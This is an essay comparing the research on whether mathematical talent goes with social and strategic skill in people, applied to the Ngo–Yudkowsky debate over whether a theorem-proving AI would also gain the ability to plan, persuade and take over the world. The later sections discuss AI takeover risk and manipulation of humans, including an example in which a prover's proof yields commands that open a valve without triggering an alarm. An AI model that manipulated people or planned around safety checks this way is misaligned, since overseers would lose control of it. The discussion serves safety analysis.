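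Students who scored higher on the Progressive Matrices chose lower numbers over ten rounds of the game and won more money. They also reasoned further ahead when they knew their opponents were able, whereas students with low scores did not adjust. Adjusting this way requires an idea of how another person thinks, so this kind of insight into people does seem to correlate with g. But the game is also an arithmetic problem, and skill at it may be weak evidence of skill in dealing with people over anything hard to express in numbers.

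In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) divided students into groups with higher and lower scores on the same kind of matrix test. Pairs within each group then repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in the short run by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. The higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate much more often. Intelligence made little difference in games without a conflict between immediate and later gains, so the advantage apparently came from working out the later consequences of a betrayal. Agreeable and conscientious students also cooperated more, but only at first.

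Skill at established games follows intelligence less closely. Hambrick and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which chess skill had an average correlation of 0.22 with cognitive ability. For fluid intelligence, the correlation was 0.33 among unranked players and 0.10 among ranked ones. This difference may not mean that intelligence matters less as players improve, because nearly all the ranked players were adults, nearly all the unranked players were young, and the studies measured the two groups' skill in different ways.

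Masunaga and Horn tested 263 players of Go, an East Asian board game that requires players to look many moves ahead. Fluid intelligence correlated at 0.27 with choosing good moves in unfamiliar positions but was not significantly related to a player's rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that a skilled player can steer a real game towards positions she already knows. In two small brain-imaging studies, elite Go players had average IQs of about 93, roughly 8 points lower than the comparison groups. The difference may not be real, because the studies included only 16 and 17 elite players, who had also spent less time at school. Even so, an average of 93 would be unlikely if playing Go at that level required a high IQ.

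Knowledge also predicted skill better than general ability did in a study of 155 students who played poker. Poker knowledge explained about 36 per cent of the variance in skills such as judging the strength of a hand, and working memory explained a further 7 per cent. Working memory helped the more knowledgeable players as much as the less knowledgeable ones.

### Planning

The standard laboratory tests of planning are puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a person moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc can't be moved until all the others are out of the way, so solving the puzzle requires setting intermediate goals. Three discs take at least seven moves and five discs at least 31.

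Hambrick and colleagues list this puzzle among the tests of executive function and note that executive function, working memory and intelligence correlate positively, sometimes at nearly 1.0 after correction for measurement error. This is the strongest evidence in people that planning and general intelligence are closely linked. But it concerns what several executive tests have in common, and people can see the whole state of a puzzle, while they never see the whole situation when making a real plan.

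Computer simulations come closer to real plans. Participants run a factory or a town without knowing how it works, and have to discover the effects of their decisions while steering it towards a goal. Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex Problem Solving and Intelligence*, combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between performance and intelligence. Roca and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 for the Hotel Task, which frontal patients found so difficult and which requires people to divide their time between five everyday jobs. A simulation is complicated but keeps participants focused on one task, whereas the jobs in the Hotel Task are easy and people mainly have to remember to switch between them.

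### Situational awareness in pilots

A pilot's situational awareness includes knowing where other aircraft are and what they are about to do. Researchers can test it in a flight simulator or ask the pilot's colleagues to rate it. Carretta, Perry and Ree (1996), in *Prediction of Situational Awareness in F-15 Pilots*, used ratings of 171 American fighter pilots by their supervisors and fellow pilots, who largely agreed with each other. Hours flown in the F-15 best predicted a high rating. Among pilots with equal experience, those with better working memory, spatial reasoning and divided attention got higher ratings, while personality and physical coordination made no difference.

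The air force had already selected these pilots for their ability, so the relation with intelligence would probably be stronger in the general population. On the other hand, colleagues may have rated some pilots highly because they thought them clever, which would inflate the relation. The importance of flying hours suggests that situational awareness depends heavily on knowing a particular environment, so a good fighter pilot might be slow to notice problems in a different setting, such as a meeting.

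Tests of judgement at work usually miss the ability to understand a situation. Rockstuhl (2015) distinguishes judging a situation, such as working out why a colleague has gone quiet, from judging how to respond. Ordinary situational judgement tests score only the response, and their written descriptions already include much of what test-takers would otherwise have to notice.

### Which skills follow g most closely

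| Ability feared in an AI | Nearest measure in people | Correlation with intelligence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in an unfamiliar setting | Running a simulated factory or town | 0.43 | 13,740 people (Stadler and colleagues) |
| Managing several tasks | Hotel Task | 0.25 | 46 people (Roca and colleagues) |
| Outthinking an opponent | Chess skill | 0.22 | 19 studies (Hambrick and colleagues) |
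| Outthinking an opponent | Choosing moves in Go | 0.27 | 263 players (Hambrick and colleagues) |
| Reading people | Recognising emotions | 0.19 | 133 samples (Schlegel and colleagues) |
| Reading people | Reading the Mind in the Eyes | 0.24 | 3,583 people (Baker and colleagues) |
| Handling people at work | Picking the best response | 0.35 | 24,656 people (McDaniel and colleagues) |
| Handling people at work | Tacit knowledge | mostly near 0, at most 0.25 | small, selected groups (Hedlund and colleagues) |
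| Gaining influence | Leadership | 0.27 | 151 samples (Judge and colleagues) |
| Deceiving people | Lying about opinions | not significant | 51 people (Wright and colleagues) |
| Grasping what is happening | Ratings of fighter pilots | positive | 171 pilots (Carretta and colleagues) |
| Persuading an expert | no standard test | – | – |
| Knowing whether it is being tested | no test | – | – |

Every figure is far below the 0.77 that Deary and colleagues found for school mathematics. Skills correlate most strongly with g when they involve new problems with definite rules, as in the simulations and the economists' games, and less strongly when they depend on years of experience in one field or on quick impressions of other people. Picking the best response at work is somewhat of an exception, perhaps because it is measured by a written test.

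Unreliable tests lower all these correlations, but not by enough to explain the gap. If a test of recognising emotions has a reliability of 0.65 and the intelligence test 0.90, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation from 0.19 to 0.25. For a true correlation of 0.77 to be measured as 0.19, the emotion test would need a reliability of about 0.07, which would make its scores almost random. Researchers can also correct too much. Psychologists long put the correlation between intelligence tests and job performance at about 0.5, until Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for restricted range and lowered the estimate to 0.31.

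A test that reliably measures the wrong thing is a bigger problem, because no formula corrects for it. Naming an expression in a photograph is a small part of understanding someone, and the whole skill might correlate with g more strongly or less strongly than that part does. The figures for planning are therefore more trustworthy than those for social skill.

These are also correlations with intelligence, not with mathematics. If mathematics were related to these skills only through intelligence, its correlation would be about 0.33 with running a simulated system (0.77 × 0.43) and 0.15 with recognising emotions. The little direct evidence suggests an even weaker relation for social skill. Among Eddy's recruits, mathematics was almost unrelated to tacit knowledge, and Schlegel and colleagues found that measures of academic achievement such as SAT scores were unrelated to recognising emotions.

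## The social and strategic skill of eminent mathematicians

Most of these correlations come from students, recruits and employees, very few of whom will prove a new theorem. Psychologists have seldom tested the social skill of leading mathematicians, and the best-known study included only one of them.

### A Fields medallist and two students

*A mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist with Asperger syndrome* (Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, 1999) describes three people with a form of autism without delayed speech or low intelligence. One was a mathematics professor who had won the Fields Medal, the nearest thing in mathematics to a Nobel Prize. The others were university students of physics and computer science.

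The three looked at photographs of people's eyes and judged what each person was thinking or feeling. They also judged whether each pair of eyes belonged to a man or a woman, to check that they could see the photographs and follow the instructions. Another test measured intuitive physics, the everyday understanding of how objects and machines behave. All three did poorly at reading mental states but had no trouble judging gender or reasoning about objects. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that theory of mind is independent of IQ, executive function and reasoning about the physical world.

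The study shows that someone can win a Fields Medal and be bad at this test. But the diagnosis requires social difficulties, so the low scores are hardly surprising. Gender is also easier to judge than mood, so a mild problem with faces in general might show up only in the mood task. Psychologists also doubt that naming expressions in photographs is a good measure of theory of mind.

Such a case could easily occur even if intelligent people were usually better at reading eyes. Baker and colleagues estimated the correlation between eyes test scores and intelligence at 0.24. If Fields medallists average three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, they should average 0.72 standard deviations above the mean on the eyes test, but about 4 per cent of them would still score more than one standard deviation below the mean. Forty-two people had won the medal by 1998, so one or two of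 them should have scored that low.

Skill with people and skill with objects may also be inversely related rather than independent. In *Studies of Theory of Mind*, Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues tested 15 boys aged 8 to 14 at a residential school for children with Asperger syndrome. The boys were worse than expected at understanding people but better than expected at intuitive physics. This pattern could come from two separate mechanisms or from a single mechanism that improves one skill and weakens the other.

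The same paper describes two earlier experiments. In one, a child photographs an object with an instant camera, and the experimenter moves the object while the picture develops. Children with autism can usually say where the object will be in the photograph. In the other, a person sees the object and leaves the room before the experimenter moves it. Many of the same children wrongly expect that person to know the new position. Both tasks require reasoning about an outdated record of the world, so the difficulty seems to lie in understanding beliefs rather than in the logic.

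### Questionnaires for students and Olympiad winners

The Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) is a questionnaire of 50 statements, such as "I am fascinated by numbers", covering five areas that include social skill, communication and attention to detail. People score a point for each answer typical of autism, so a high score for social skill means poor social skill. For *The Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ)*, Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues (2001) sent the questionnaire to several groups, including Cambridge students and winners of the UK Mathematics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

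| Group | Number of people | Total (out of 50) | Social skill (out of 10) | Communication (out of 10) | Attention to detail (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic adults of normal intelligence | 58 | 35.8 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Olympiad winners | 16 | 24.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Mathematics students | 85 | 21.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Male humanities students | 119 | 17.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
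| Randomly chosen adults | 174 | 16.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 5.3 |

Mathematics students had the highest average score of any subject, above the scores of about four in five randomly chosen adults. The Olympiad winners scored higher than the mathematics students, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). All but one of the winners were male, so the fairest comparison is with male humanities students, whom they outscored by 6.8 points, a large difference.

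However, the winners did not report worse communication than the humanities students. The communication statements cover skills such as reading between the lines and telling when a listener is getting bored, which matter a good deal for persuasion. The difference in social skill was much larger, with the winners scoring three points worse than the humanities students. But five of the ten social skill statements are about preferences, such as liking to meet new people or preferring a library to a party. Only the other five concern ability, such as being a good diplomat. The preference statements could account for all three points. Baron-Cohen and colleagues published the answers to each statement for the other groups but not for the winners.

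The screening questionnaire includes preferences because autistic people might misjudge their own behaviour. When parents filled in a shortened version about their autistic adult children, they gave scores 2.8 points higher than their children had given themselves. Including preferences is a sensible precaution for screening, but it mixes inclination with ability. The risk of misjudgement also makes mathematicians' own ratings a poor substitute for watching them deal with people.

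Averages are also a poor guide to individuals. Baron-Cohen and colleagues suggest that autism becomes likely at a score of 32, which about 2 per cent of randomly chosen adults reached. If the mathematics students' scores follow a bell-shaped curve, about 6 per cent of them would reach it. That is nearly three times the usual proportion, but 94 per cent would still score in the ordinary range. Only a fifth of the Cambridge students returned the questionnaire, and those with a personal interest in autism may have been the most likely to do so.

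Baron-Cohen interviewed 11 of the students who scored 32 or more. Seven met the criteria for autism or Asperger syndrome, but he diagnosed none of them, partly because none complained of being unhappy. Many said that nobody at university minded their "desire not to be sociable" or their absorption in subjects such as mathematics and computing. But all 11 had been lonely or bullied at school, or had found it hard to make friends. Their social lives probably reflected both difficulty with socializing and a preference for less of it, and a questionnaire can't separate the two.

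Baron-Cohen's group also asked Cambridge undergraduates whether they had been diagnosed with autism. Seven of 378 mathematics students said yes, compared with one of 414 students in other subjects. The comparison is based on only eight diagnoses, and 98 per cent of the mathematics students reported none.

A larger survey found the same pattern. *The Autism Spectrum Quotient in Mathematicians* (Buckingham, Warrier and colleagues, 2018) reports AQ scores collected online from 1,049 students and graduates of leading mathematics departments around the world. Among those who neither had autism nor suspected they did, men averaged 21.35, compared with 17.89 for men in general, and women averaged 20.46, compared with 14.88 for women in general. The women differed more from the norm for their sex than the men did, and the usual gap between men and women almost disappeared.

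The standard deviation was 7.94, so about a third of these male mathematicians would have fewer autistic traits than the average man. The survey can't show how common autism is among mathematicians, because people who wonder whether they are autistic are surely more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. 80 of the participants had a diagnosis and another 222 suspected that they were autistic, which together made up 29 per cent of the sample.

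Buckingham and colleagues say their results confirm a strong association between autistic traits and mathematical talent. But they compared people who had chosen mathematics with people who mostly had not, and did not measure how good anyone was at it. Giannelis and colleagues' genetic study found a small negative correlation between autism and the quantitative factor. Autistic traits may therefore do more to draw people to mathematics than to make them good at it.

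### Diagnoses of the dead

Some writers have looked for autism in the biographies of great mathematicians. In *Autism in Mathematicians* (2003), the mathematician Ioan James accepts that such diagnoses are speculative, because the records lack some of the information a doctor would ask for. He still writes that there is little doubt about Newton, Cavendish, Einstein and Dirac, and suggests that Riemann and Banach might also be considered. He concedes that none of the many detailed biographies of Einstein mentions the condition.

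The Independent's *Were Einstein and Newton afflicted by an obscure form of autism?* lists some evidence against diagnosing Einstein with Asperger syndrome. He had close friends and many affairs, and he spoke out on political questions. Baron-Cohen replied that passion and a concern for justice are compatible with the syndrome, and that most people who have it struggle with casual chatting. He may be right, but biographers rarely record how well their subjects chatted, so the diagnosis becomes very hard to refute if friendships and political activity don't count against it.

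Even proponents of these diagnoses don't apply them to every eminent mathematician. According to ThatsMaths' *X+Y and the Special Triangle* (2022), James and the psychiatrist Michael Fitzgerald wrote a book about some twenty great mathematicians, some of whom showed no sign of autism or any similar condition.

James offers a plausible reason why autistic traits might help. He quotes Hans Asperger, the Viennese doctor after whom the syndrome was named, who thought that autistic people easily give up their other interests for a career, which many people find very unpleasant. Asperger found many autistic people with mathematical ability who had succeeded in their professions, including mathematicians, industrial chemists and senior civil servants. James adds that autistic people often learn to compensate for a lack of empathy and to appear to interact normally. Some people may therefore learn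 a social skill by deliberate reasoning that others learn without effort. If so, their scores on a quick test of expressions would underestimate what they could do with time to think.

### Intelligence and personality of creative mathematicians

In *The Making of a Scientist* (1953), the American psychologist Anne Roe reported on 64 eminent scientists she had interviewed and tested. She had no separate group of mathematicians, and the closest group was the theoretical physicists. The scientists took difficult tests, and Roe converted their scores roughly to IQs. The median was 166 for verbal ability, 154 for mathematics and 137 for spatial ability, and the lowest verbal score was 121. The physicists did not take the mathematics test because it was too easy for them.

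The theoretical physicists in Roe's study did better on the verbal test than any other group, including the psychologists and anthropologists. So the most mathematical people in the study were not weak with words, the main tool of persuasion. But many of the physicists had been shy, solitary boys, while the social scientists had been much more interested in other people from an early age. This contrast fits a difference in inclination better than a difference in ability, though Roe did not test anyone's ability to persuade.

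In *Mathematicians: The Creative Researcher and the Average PhD* (1970), Ravenna Helson and Richard Crutchfield compared men whom other mathematicians considered highly creative with men who had the same degree but a more ordinary record. The two groups differed more in personality and ways of working than in measured intelligence. Helson reached a similar conclusion about women in *Women Mathematicians and the Creative Personality* (1971). The most creative women were introverted, rebelliously independent and unwilling to be influenced by others.

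Intelligence could still be important in mathematics despite these results. Everyone in the studies had a doctorate, which severely restricted the range of ability, and the intelligence tests of the time could not distinguish well between such able people. A mathematician who resists influence, for example by ignoring her colleagues' opinions about which problems are worth solving, might still be very good at changing their minds.

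### Later careers of Olympiad contestants

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule traced the later mathematical work of a much larger group, 4,710 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point at the Olympiad, out of a maximum of 42, was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications and 4.5 per cent more citations. Olympiad gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten best mathematics departments.

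Competition talent at 17 or 18 is thus a good sign of research talent, but only about 22 per cent of the contestants took a doctorate in mathematics. The rest included engineers, doctors, traders and programmers. The study did not set out to measure how well they did, so a contestant who ran a large company would appear in its data as someone with no mathematical publications.

The study gives the best evidence that opportunity matters. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34 per cent fewer papers and received 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same Olympiad scores. If a shortage of universities and money can hide that much mathematical talent, similar shortages could also hide political or commercial talent. Someone may never become a minister or an executive for lack of skill, but also for lack of money, contacts or the right citizenship.

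### Mathematicians who sought influence

John von Neumann (1903–57) is the most impressive example of a strategically influential mathematician. He came from Hungary to Princeton in the 1930s and, according to Ellenberg (2025) in *Americans to Celebrate*, reshaped mathematics, physics and computer science over the next two decades. He invented game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. During the Second World War he helped design the explosive charges for the plutonium bomb. In the early 1950s he chaired a committee that urged the US Air Force to speed up its development of intercontinental missiles, and it did. In 1955 he joined the Atomic Energy Commission, the five-member body in charge of American nuclear weapons and power.

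Generals and officials kept asking for von Neumann's advice for more than ten years. Many other physicists and mathematicians had the technical knowledge they needed, so he must also have been unusually good at explaining himself and getting people to agree. His judgement is harder to assess than his influence. According to his obituary in Life magazine, he favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could attack America. No president took this advice, and the two countries never fought the war that he thought almost inevitable. In 1955 he predicted in Fortune magazine that technology would cause a crisis "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980, but that prediction is too vague to judge right or wrong.

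Jim Simons (1938–2024) won a major prize for geometry and then made a fortune in finance. According to Gregory Zuckerman's biography, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), his Medallion fund earned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. The fund traded by computer on patterns that mathematicians and programmers had found in prices, so its returns largely reflect the power of mathematics applied to markets. Simons's ability to choose people and keep them working together is better evidence of practical skill. At 30 he took over the mathematics department at Stony Brook University, which he turned into a leading centre for geometry. He later persuaded academics with no experience of finance to join his firm. He evidently had considerable social skill, and it contributed to his success.

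Nicușor Dan won gold medals with perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiads of 1987 and 1988, took a doctorate in Paris, and became president of Romania in May 2025. His career is the most direct test of persuasion among these lives, because he had to persuade millions of people who had no interest in mathematics. Before becoming mayor of Bucharest in 2020, he spent years campaigning against illegal building in the city, lost two elections for mayor, and founded a party that he left within a year or so. In the first round of the presidential election he got about 21 per cent of the vote, roughly half as much as the nationalist George Simion, but he won the second round with nearly 54 per cent.

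Luck clearly helped Dan, since many Romanians voted for him mainly to stop Simion, and he could stand only because the constitutional court had cancelled the 2024 election. But he lost repeatedly before he won, which suggests that he either learned to campaign or was patient enough to wait for his chance. Journalists often describe him as a dull speaker, and if they are right, his career shows that political success doesn't always require charm.

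All three men had strong reasons to try, so their careers are a better measure of maximal performance than a shy professor's social life is. Their careers show that exceptional mathematical ability can accompany exceptional influence, but not how often it does, because nobody has counted the mathematicians who lost elections or lost their investors' money.

### Mathematicians who withdrew

Kurt Gödel (1906–78) proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. He coped much less well with practical life. When he applied for American citizenship in 1947, he tried to explain to the judge that the constitution would allow a dictatorship. His friends Albert Einstein and Oskar Morgenstern, who had come with him, had hoped to keep him off the subject. In later life he was so afraid of poison that he depended on his wife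 to make his food safe, and he starved to death after she went into hospital.

Gödel's death is a clear case of inability rather than a lack of interest in staying alive, but it was caused by mental illness, which also affects people with no gift for logic. He had kept close friends for decades, so he must have been able to deal with people. The citizenship hearing is more ambiguous. Gödel may not have realised that the judge wanted a simple answer, or he may have realised it and thought a flaw in the constitution more important.

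In the 1960s, Alexander Grothendieck (1928–2014) led one of the most productive groups in the history of mathematics. He gave other mathematicians problems that suited them and persuaded them to spend years on his programme, which takes social skill, at least with people who share one's interests. He left his institute in 1970 after learning that it received some military money, and founded a movement against war and environmental destruction. The movement attracted a few mathematicians but had little influence on governments and faded within about five years. He is famous for spending his last years as a recluse in a village in the Pyrenees.

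Grothendieck's political failure is better evidence of his limits than his later isolation, because he badly wanted to succeed in politics, whereas he chose isolation after years of working with many collaborators. Although he could inspire mathematicians, he could not build a lasting political movement. Even this failure is hard to interpret, since most radical movements fail, including those led by skilled politicians.

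Grigori Perelman, born in 1966, proved the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about three-dimensional shapes. He refused a Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar prize in 2010, and gave up mathematics as a profession. His record shows much more clearly that he was unwilling to live as a prominent mathematician than that he was unable to, though people often take him as proof that geniuses can't cope with the world. In 2003 he toured American universities to explain his proof and answered experts' questions about it. He objected to the million-dollar prize because he thought the American mathematician Richard Hamilton deserved as much credit as he did. His standards may seem extreme, but turning down money for a stated moral reason is not evidence of poor social understanding.

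The Fields medallist Richard Borcherds is a less extreme case and gives better evidence of a real difficulty. In *Moonshine and the mathematician* (Singh, 1998), he said that he had five of the six signs of Asperger syndrome that he had once read about. He preferred reading a paper to talking to its author, disliked collaborating and no longer taught. All of that could be preference. But he also wanted other mathematicians to understand one of his most original ideas, and he failed to get it across. They ignored it for years, which disappointed him, and he admitted that this was partly his own fault. The idea was also extremely difficult, so a better communicator might have had to wait too. Borcherds has since put hundreds of lectures online, which suggests that his reluctance to teach in 1998 was not a fixed inability.

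### Fame as a biased sample

Biographers write more about mathematicians who advised presidents or starved to death than about those who taught, published and had ordinary family lives. A list of famous mathematicians therefore over-represents people with very high or very low social skill, and adding more names does not correct this.

Suppose 10,000 mathematicians are all three standard deviations above the population mean in mathematical ability. The table shows how many of them would be exceptionally good or bad at dealing with people, meaning at least two standard deviations above or below the mean, if both abilities follow a bell-shaped distribution.

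| Correlation between mathematical and social skill | Exceptionally good with people | Exceptionally bad with people |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 12 | 1,240 |
| 0 | 230 | 230 |
| 0.3 | 1,240 | 12 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the mathematicians who are exceptionally good with people outnumber those who are exceptionally bad with them by about 100 to 1. A writer could still fill a book with the 12 who are exceptionally bad, or with 12 who are exceptionally good if the correlation were −0.3. Three famous examples on each side are therefore compatible with every row of the table.

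To find out which row is right, researchers would have to test a random sample of leading mathematicians and a comparison group on persuasion or strategy. Apparently nobody has done so. The surveys of mathematicians asked about habits and preferences but did not test social skill, and neither did Meier, Vogel and Grabner. The 1999 study tested one leading mathematician, who was included because he had a diagnosis.

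Recruiting the participants would be possible. Plus Magazine reports that Baron-Cohen's team collected DNA from 61 professors of mathematics or theoretical physics, including winners of prizes such as the Fields Medal. People who will give a blood or saliva sample for research might also agree to spend an hour negotiating with a stranger. The Swedish military records used in the studies of chief executives and politicians already contain some of the necessary data. Researchers could use them to compare men who later took doctorates in mathematics with other men of the same intelligence.

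The Swedish ratings were made at about age 18, before a career in mathematics could have changed anyone's social habits. They would not show how well a mathematician can persuade an expert or plan against an opponent. To test this, researchers would need tasks that give mathematicians a reason to try, such as a negotiation in which participants keep the money they win.

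## The argument from human minds to AI systems

Even a perfect study of mathematicians would describe only people. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about AI from it needs a reason to think that machines will resemble people in the relevant way. One argument supports the bundling claim:

1. Humans have no evolved faculty for proving theorems, so they use mental machinery that evolved for making tools, planning and dealing with other people.
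2. Training an AI to prove hard theorems will produce similar machinery.
3. A system with that machinery needs little else to plan and persuade.
4. Therefore an AI that can prove hard theorems will be close to being a planner and a persuader.

A separation argument supports the safety plans instead:

1. Some people have great mathematical talent without much practical, social or strategic skill.
2. Whatever is possible in people is possible in machines.
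3. The talent would still be strong enough, on its own, to produce the proofs that the plans need.
4. Therefore engineers could build a useful theorem prover that can't plan or persuade.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation

The bundling argument comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for about two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. He defended it in a long online conversation with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present what he said there as his main ideas, because he was replying to Ngo and would have said different things to someone else.

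Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He imagined training one AI system to prove theorems that another sets for it. Ngo expected the prover to become far better than any human without acquiring goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo didn't know what proving theorems requires, and so imagined mathematical ability to be more separate from other abilities than it is. He said people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they apply to making stone handaxes and dealing with one another. Yudkowsky thought that if Ngo knew how people do this, Ngo would find it more plausible that an AI trained on proofs could also make handaxes and manipulate people.

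Ngo pointed out that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would too readily assume that any mind able to see could also hear. Not knowing the mechanisms therefore doesn't support either side, and the bundling argument needs evidence for its premises.

### The abilities people reuse to prove theorems

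Written proofs are only about 2,500 years old, or roughly 100 generations, and few people in any generation have written one. Evolution can hardly have produced a special faculty for proof in that time, so people must be using older abilities to write them.

It is less clear which other abilities contribute to mathematical ability. In Yudkowsky's account, our ancestors reached a point where outwitting other people brought large advantages. Outwitting people requires a mental model of them, and someone who can model a neighbour can use the same skill to model herself. Yudkowsky thinks this capacity for reflection did a great deal to make human intelligence general. If he is right, reasoning about people contributed to the ability to do mathematics.

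The human evidence supports this account better for planning than for social skill. In brain scans of mathematicians, advanced mathematics activates areas for number and space, along with a network that is active in many difficult tasks. Some excellent mathematicians also have serious trouble reading people, which would be surprising if proofs depended heavily on the machinery used for reading people. But every mathematician has to set intermediate goals. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, an online essay about the uses of a theorem-proving AI, quotes Yudkowsky as telling Ngo, "Human math is very much about goals". He meant that people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones.

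Yudkowsky has also said that if humans were fully general, they would be as good at programming as they are at running or throwing. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* replies that evolution did not give humans specific cognitive capabilities. If people acquire most of their abilities through general learning, mathematical and social skills may go together because children practise both, and a system that practised only proofs might learn nothing else.

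A commenter on the conversation raised a more basic objection by asking whether we could have observed anything else. Evolution never selected for proving theorems, so any evolved animal that proves them must use abilities it has for other reasons. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that every strong prover needs the abilities used for dealing with people, and a 50% chance that some could do without them. Human mathematicians would reuse old abilities in either case, so learning that they do should not change those odds.

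The commenter still counted the human case as some evidence for Yudkowsky, because it shows that at least one workable design for a theorem prover can also reason about people. But the two abilities may go together in humans because evolution gave us a general-purpose way of reasoning that we use for both. If so, the link may be weak evidence about a machine that evolution didn't produce.

Human evidence shows that the mental machinery for using tools, making plans and dealing with people is enough for mathematics, given the right education. The bundling claim requires the reverse, that machinery good enough for mathematics is nearly enough for everything else. The first doesn't imply the second, just as a laptop's ability to do arithmetic doesn't imply that a pocket calculator can be used to write a letter.

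### Differences between training and natural selection

Ngo doubted that training would produce the same machinery as evolution. Genes pass on little knowledge of the world, so every child has to learn it afresh, and this favours brains that can cope with new tasks. A neural network, by contrast, keeps what it learned in training. Our ancestors also had to survive all day, whereas an AI in training may only have to solve mathematical problems. Yudkowsky accepted both points.

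One reader rejected the point about genes, arguing that most human DNA does nothing useful, so space for more knowledge can't be scarce. Another replied that natural selection can protect only a limited amount of useful DNA from harmful mutations. If so, Ngo's contrast still holds, but the limit is how much DNA selection can protect rather than the size of the genome.

Ngo also argued that evolution had optimised the brain for gaining power but hardly at all for science. He concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far an AI can get in science without also becoming able to take over the world.

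He expects the abilities to overlap because a hard problem contains many smaller ones. Training could produce a separate solution for each, but it is likely to produce methods that work for all of them first. This probably applies to proofs too, but the smaller problems in a proof are all mathematical, so the shared methods need not include any understanding of people.

Ngo suggested a way to measure the pressure on an AI to understand humans. If engineers train an AI to design microscopic machines, the measure is how much extra reward it would get from starting to model humans, compared with becoming a better engineer. An AI that only submits proofs to checking software would gain nothing from modelling humans, because the software has no psychology to exploit. It would gain something if people also rated how well it explains its proofs.

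Yudkowsky replied that evolution never rewarded our ancestors for building nuclear reactors either. It rewarded them for making handaxes and scheming, and the resulting brains could also build reactors. This example shows that a process can produce abilities it never rewarded. It is weaker evidence about a theorem prover, because our ancestors' survival depended on a wide range of skills, whereas a proof checker rewards only valid proofs.

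### Yudkowsky's concession about shallow provers

Yudkowsky also described a kind of theorem prover that would not resemble a human mathematician. It might memorise a vast number of fairly shallow patterns by training against itself. A separate search program would decide which steps to try, as in AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go. The search program could be powerful without being able to reflect on itself. Yudkowsky thought it would plausibly be much easier to make a superhuman prover of this kind non-agentic, meaning that it would not pursue goals in the world.

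Yudkowsky's example was the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. He thought a shallow system might prove it through sheer breadth of memory and depth of search, although he wasn't sure. He also said he wouldn't know how to build a world-saving mathematical AI without killing everybody. His concession doesn't cover the more ambitious system Ngo had in mind, an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than people do but perhaps understands nothing else.

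The concession is hard to apply because nobody has a precise test of depth. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on a rough one, which is to give a system an example slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky said he would have liked to predict that a language model could learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But he had already seen from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, that the two tasks were closer than that. Four years later, *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, still drew a distinction based on depth, suggesting that ChatGPT relied on more patterns than a child does, but shallower ones.

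Memorised patterns are most useful for proving theorems that resemble old ones. If proving very different theorems requires deeper understanding, the concession applies least to the systems mathematicians would most like to have. Yudkowsky similarly thought that an AI trained only on domains like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were only at the level of a "village idiot", but he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level.

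### From proofs to plans and persuasion

Ngo suggested that a system could be good at planning without being dangerous if it only wrote plans for a given situation and goal, and didn't act on them. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer than a system that pursues goals itself. But he argued that if someone gave it a description of the real world, it would produce real-world plans that a short program could carry out. He thought the danger came mainly from the ability to find plans that work, whether or not the system had goals of its own.

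The same applies to a theorem prover. Suppose engineers describe a chemical plant in a formal language and ask for a proof that some sequence of commands opens a certain valve without setting off an alarm. If the proof works by giving an example, it contains the commands. The prover has then made a plan, though it has learned only to prove theorems. It can therefore plan for anything people have described formally, including all computer programs, since a program's text is already a formal description.

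Planning over months may require other abilities too. Ngo contrasted mathematics with running a company, which requires long-term memory, motivation and consistent behaviour over long periods. An AI that had practised only tasks lasting hours or days might be excellent at them but forget what it was doing after a week. Somewhat similarly, some patients with frontal brain injuries do well on intelligence tests but can't keep track of a list of errands. Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could rely on such a limit. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled passages of about 4,000.

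Persuasion is further from proof than opening a valve is. A prover could find the commands that open a valve because engineers had described the valve formally, but nobody has a formal description of the engineer that would let it calculate which words would persuade her. It would have to learn about people from text or conversation. An AI becomes a threat to people when it starts to reason about them. Yudkowsky had said that every AI output affects the world, and a commenter replied that the outputs of a program playing Pac-Man do too, yet even its best possible strategy is harmless.

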